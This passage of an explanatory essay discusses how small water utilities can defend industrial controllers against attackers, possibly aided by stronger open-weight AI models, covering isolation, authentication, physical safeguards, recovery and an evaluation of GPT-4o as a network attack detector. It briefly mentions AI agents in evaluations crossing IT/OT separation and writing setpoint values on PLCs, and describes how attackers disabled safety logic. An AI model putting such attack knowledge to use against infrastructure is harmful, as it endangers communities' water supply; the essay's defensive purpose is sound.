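The risk a release adds depends on which models people can already download. Another model at the level of GLM-5.2 gives attackers almost nothing new, so withholding it would hurt defenders more than it would protect them. The decision is harder for the first open-weight model that can do something earlier ones can't, such as reliably controlling an unfamiliar industrial process. Delaying that release by six months would help if utilities used the time to prepare, and the developer could still release the model afterwards.

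## Protecting the plant itself

Delaying the release of a stronger model helps a waterworks only if the waterworks uses the time to improve its defences. It can keep intruders away from its controllers, limit what an intruder can change, stop bad commands from causing damage, and shorten the outage if damage happens. Learning more about machinery, from a model or elsewhere, helps an attacker much more against some of these defences than against others.

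### Keeping intruders away from the controllers

Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems in July 2026. These systems were exposed to the internet, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. Disconnecting such a controller from the internet stops any attacker who has no other way in, even one who understands pumps well. For staff who need remote access, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) recommends a secure gateway, a guarded computer that every outside connection must pass through.

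A utility can't disconnect a modem it doesn't know about. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that owners may not realise that contractors' remote connections have left their controllers exposed, so the agencies recommend taking an inventory first. Large companies overlook connections too. *The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls* (Lee and Conway, 2022) describes how attackers entered Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 through a remote-access connection that the company no longer used but had never removed.

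Separating IT from OT gives attackers another barrier to cross. Better security skills make it easier to cross, as AISI's agents showed on Zero Energy, but better engineering knowledge doesn't. Lee and Conway consider complete isolation unrealistic almost everywhere outside nuclear plants, because most plants have to share data. They recommend having as few connections as possible, so that staff can watch each one and cut it in an emergency. If data only has to leave the plant, it can go through a data diode, which is hardware that lets data out but not in. The diode blocks commands from engineers as well as attackers.

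### Limiting what an intruder can change

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so an intruder who reaches the login page can't get in with a guessed password alone. Lee and Conway think most industrial sites can use it safely, and would start with connections from outside. If a device doesn't support it, the gateway in front of the device can do the checking.

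Some PLCs also have a physical key switch that someone has to turn by hand at the controller. In the "run" position, it blocks changes to the control program, configuration and built-in software. The FBI and EPA advise keeping the switch in "run" except during updates. They also advise checking the program before switching to "run", because if an attacker has already altered it, the switch would keep the altered version in place.

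Even when the program is locked, operators usually need to change setpoints while it runs. PLCBench's agents only wrote values, so a locked program would probably not have stopped them. Engineering knowledge does help an attacker here, because the attacker has to know which of the still-writable values matter.

### Keeping a bad command from causing damage

Protective logic on the same controller as the control program does little once an intruder can change that program. In July, the FBI and other agencies reported that attackers' changes had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, which let systems enter unsafe conditions without alerting operators. In one case, the altered program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

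A separate safety system prevents this if attackers can't reach it too, but they can try to break into a safety controller that shares a network with the other controllers. Triton's makers loaded code into a safety controller in 2017, and the agencies' August warning includes safety controllers among the targeted controller models.

The float switch on the village tank has no software to change, and an overflow pipe is simpler still. The pump can't deliver more than 15 litres a second, however much an attacker knows. Even if the village draws almost nothing at night, a pipe that can carry away 15 litres a second will keep the water below the top of the walls, whatever the PLC commands.

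Physical limits are the defence least affected by better AI models, but each one covers only the hazard it was built for, so knowledge can still help an attacker find ways to cause harm that the designer didn't guard against. The float switch, for example, doesn't prevent wear from starting the pump too often. A timer in the pump's power supply would, but the plant may not have one.

### Shortening the outage

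The FBI and EPA found that the effect of the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that workers in Braham, Minnesota, noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody in the town of about 1,700 people (Bluefield Research, *Water Utility Cybersecurity*, 2026) lost water, because its water tower usually holds enough for two days.

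The village tank would have left much less time. At a level of 3 metres it holds 30,000 litres, which lasts 100 minutes at 5 litres a second, so a team as quick as Braham's would have had 10 minutes to spare. More storage can make up for a slower response, and it helps equally whether the cause is a skilled attacker or a broken pump.

Some utilities had a harder time recovering. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reports that the attacks led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to operate manually for long periods. A more knowledgeable attacker could prolong an outage by tampering with the backups or damaging equipment that takes months to replace. The FBI and EPA advise checking a backup for malicious changes before restoring it, and testing standby systems regularly. A spare PLC with the right program on it is fairly cheap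 to keep, but a spare compressor or large transformer is expensive.

### The five SANS controls

Lee and Conway's paper, published by the SANS Institute, sets out five controls that they consider the minimum for an industrial site:

| Control | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Incident response plan | Choosing the attacks to prepare for and practising how to keep the plant running through them |
| Defensible architecture | Having few connections, knowing the most important equipment, and being able to disconnect quickly |
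| Network monitoring | Recording and interpreting the messages that controllers exchange |
| Secure remote access | Finding every outside connection and protecting it, with multi-factor authentication where possible |
| Risk-based vulnerability management | Dealing first with the flaws that would help an attacker most |

The response plan comes first because it determines what the other four must achieve. Lee and Conway suggest preparing for two or three attacks that have happened in the industry, plus one that the plant's engineers worry about.

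Monitoring can also explain ordinary faults. At one power producer, a gas turbine that was down for maintenance started without an operator's command. Investigators used network records to trace the start signal to a bright new touchscreen, and worked out that a moth had triggered it by hitting the screen.

None of the five controls requires an independent safety system or a physical limit. A plant could implement all five and still have no float switch, so it needs to involve its process engineers as well as its security staff.

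### Is prevention still enough?

Dragos claims that OT security strategies based only on prevention will become less effective as AI models improve. It still considers firewalls and good passwords necessary, but argues that plants also need to detect and respond to intruders who get past them.

Dragos sells monitoring, and its paper *The SANS ICS Five Critical Controls* promotes the company's platform as an "ideal starting point" for the five controls. The controls aren't independent support for Dragos's position, because its chief executive, Robert Lee, co-wrote them. However, Lee and Conway were already making the argument in 2022, so Dragos didn't invent it to profit from fears about AI. They wrote that 60 to 95% of the guidance in the best-known security frameworks was about prevention, and that many organisations spent as little as 5% of their resources on detection, response and recovery.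 They gave no source for either figure. The five agencies behind the August warning also recommend monitoring, and name Dragos's product alongside two competitors'.

Dragos's own case fits the claim poorly, because a password stopped the attack at Monterrey. Most of the public information about the July attacks also suggests that preventive measures were missing. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that better AI detection isn't the main answer and that plants should stop giving attackers a path to critical systems, though he too has products to sell. In Dragos's favour, WaterISAC reports that the July targets included organisations with mature security programmes, so prevention evidently fails even at organisations that take it seriously.

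Detection prevents damage only if *d* + *r* < *t*, where *d* is the time needed to notice the intruder, *r* is the time needed to respond, and *t* is the time the attacker needs to cause harm. Without its float switch, the village tank overflows 15 minutes after the water passes its normal upper level, so *t* is 15 minutes. If the alarm comes after 5 minutes and the operator on call needs 20 to get there, the operator arrives too late. AI that shortens *t* therefore weakens detection as well as prevention. Dragos acknowledges that AI leaves defenders less time between a breach of the office network and an attempt to break into industrial systems.

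The claim is persuasive for a large plant with staff on duty at night. A small waterworks would have nobody to watch a monitoring system, so it would do better to remove its exposed modem and fit a float switch before buying one.

### AI that watches the network

A model could do some of the plant's monitoring. Operators have long used other kinds of machine learning to spot unusual activity on office networks, but *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit example of generative AI in use on operational technology in the reports it reviewed.

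In April 2026, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two public collections of industrial network traffic. The model had to label each message normal or critical, where critical meant any message sent during an attack or other dangerous activity. It got written instructions and a few examples but no extra training. Kong and colleagues compared it with conventional detectors trained on the same kind of data, including one called LightGBM:

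| Traffic collection | Detector | Messages labelled correctly | Critical messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeMay (2016) | GPT-4o | 98.2% | 100% |
| LeMay (2016) | LightGBM | 99.9% | 100% |
| CIC (2023) | GPT-4o | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| CIC (2023) | LightGBM | 97.6% | 88.2% |

In a control room, even these scores could mean many false alarms. On the LeMay data, GPT-4o missed no attacks, so all its errors were false alarms. The published scores imply that about 46% of the messages were normal, so it wrongly flagged nearly 4% of those (1.78/46). If a PLC exchanged one message a second, GPT-4o would raise more than 3,000 false alarms a day, compared with about 130 for LightGBM. At the study's prices, checking every message would cost roughly $36 to $123 a day.

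GPT-4o's win on the CIC data deserves little weight until someone explains an inconsistency in the published results. Kong and colleagues report that they tested every detector on the same messages. But their figures for accuracy, the share of critical messages caught, and F1 score (which combines that share with the proportion of alarms that were correct) imply that about 41% of the messages were critical in GPT-4o's test and only about 20% in LightGBM's.

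The model was also given only a summary of each message, such as its direction, type, length and timing, not the values inside. A command that raises the village's upper setpoint to 5 metres could look the same as one that raises it to 3.2. An attacker who understands the process and sends a few well-chosen commands at ordinary times would be the hardest to catch this way.

One practical advantage of the approach is that a plant could use it without first collecting labelled examples of attacks on its own network. The model also cites the parts of a message it based each alarm on, and removing those parts reversed 95% of its critical labels. Kong and colleagues propose the approach as an aid to human analysts. A newer model with access to the values and the plant's drawings might do much better, but the study didn't test that.

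Models can also find flaws before attackers do. The relay-software flaws from Dragos's mock power plant and the router flaws that CERT Polska found with OpenAI's help are early examples from 2026. Two cases give little indication of how many flaws remain in industrial products. A discovery protects a plant only after the manufacturer writes a fix and the plant installs it.

### Why fixes arrive slowly

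Industrial equipment is harder to update than an office computer, which can install an update overnight and restart. The equipment may stay in service for 30 years, and Lee and Conway point out that an update can have unknown effects or require a restart that the plant can't easily schedule. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a fix released at a random time waits six months on average. The agencies also advise first testing each update on separate equipment, which a small utility may not have.

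Plants often have no patch to install. The security company Securin studied 236 suppliers to the water industry and found that 42% of the flaws it identified had no fix from the manufacturer, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Manufacturers also stop releasing fixes for products they no longer support, and the FBI and EPA recommend replacing or isolating those products.

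Lee and Conway argue that most flaws don't need immediate action. Using Dragos's annual figures, they estimate that about 4% of the flaws found in industrial environments each year do, because attackers already exploit them or would gain new abilities from them. At least another 10% are useless to attackers or wrongly reported. A plant can monitor the rest, or block their use by turning off services it doesn't need.

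The 4% figure dates from before models could write exploits well. If AI makes exploits easy to write, attackers will use some flaws that previously weren't worth the effort, and the share needing urgent action should rise. But faster patching would help less than this suggests, because many attacks on OT don't need a flaw. An intruder who understands the process can do harm with functions operators use every day.

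### Utilities with nobody to do the work

Philip Stupak of the security association ISC2 said in October that a small American water utility typically has one to three technical employees who cover several roles (MeriTalk, *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity*, 2026). John Watters, a security executive quoted by SC Media, describes utilities where one person looks after everything from email to the PLCs. He calls the agencies' advice good but says most small utilities can't and won't build their own OT security programmes.

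Watters wants direct support, shared detection tools and regional coordination. Texas is trying something similar. In August it launched Project Watershed 250, which offers water utilities free assessments, tools and help fixing problems. The state also runs regional security centres where university students gain experience. Sharing specialists makes sense because a small waterworks rarely needs one full time. Crichton and colleagues likewise recommended more mutual assistance, such as lending staff during an emergency. Neither approach provides someone on site in the middle of the night, so the utility still has to be able to run its pumps by hand.

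Jen Easterly, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has called for a grant programme of at least $3 billion over several years for state and local governments, ASIS International reports. She wants part of it to pay for new water controls, manual controls and physical safety mechanisms. Hammer cites an official figure of about 50,000 community water systems, so even if all $3 billion went to them, each would get about $60,000. That could replace several old controllers at a small site, but it wouldn't pay a security specialist for long.

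Easterly also wants manufacturers to sell equipment with secure settings and modern authentication from the start, so that small-town operators don't have to be security experts. This would help only gradually, as utilities replace their old equipment. If they replace it every 30 years at a steady rate, only a sixth of their equipment will be new after five years.

Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry coalition for OT security, has asked for renewed grants and a binding federal directive that requires basic protections. Such directives normally bind federal agencies, so covering a town's waterworks would probably require separate legislation. Most of the water systems the EPA inspected were breaking existing rules in 2024, which suggests another rule would change little without money or staff.

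Little is publicly known about how many utilities have acted. TechRadar reports that 791 controllers of one model involved in the July attacks were still accessible online on 17 November, almost four months later. Without a comparable count from July, we can't tell how many utilities had disconnected theirs. About seven in ten of the exposed units used mobile networks, often through modems that contractors had installed without proper records.

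The FBI and EPA noticed that contractors had given several victims similar network setups, which may have helped the attackers repeat their success. A contractor that corrects its standard setup and revisits its old sites could therefore protect dozens of towns, including those with nobody to read the warnings.
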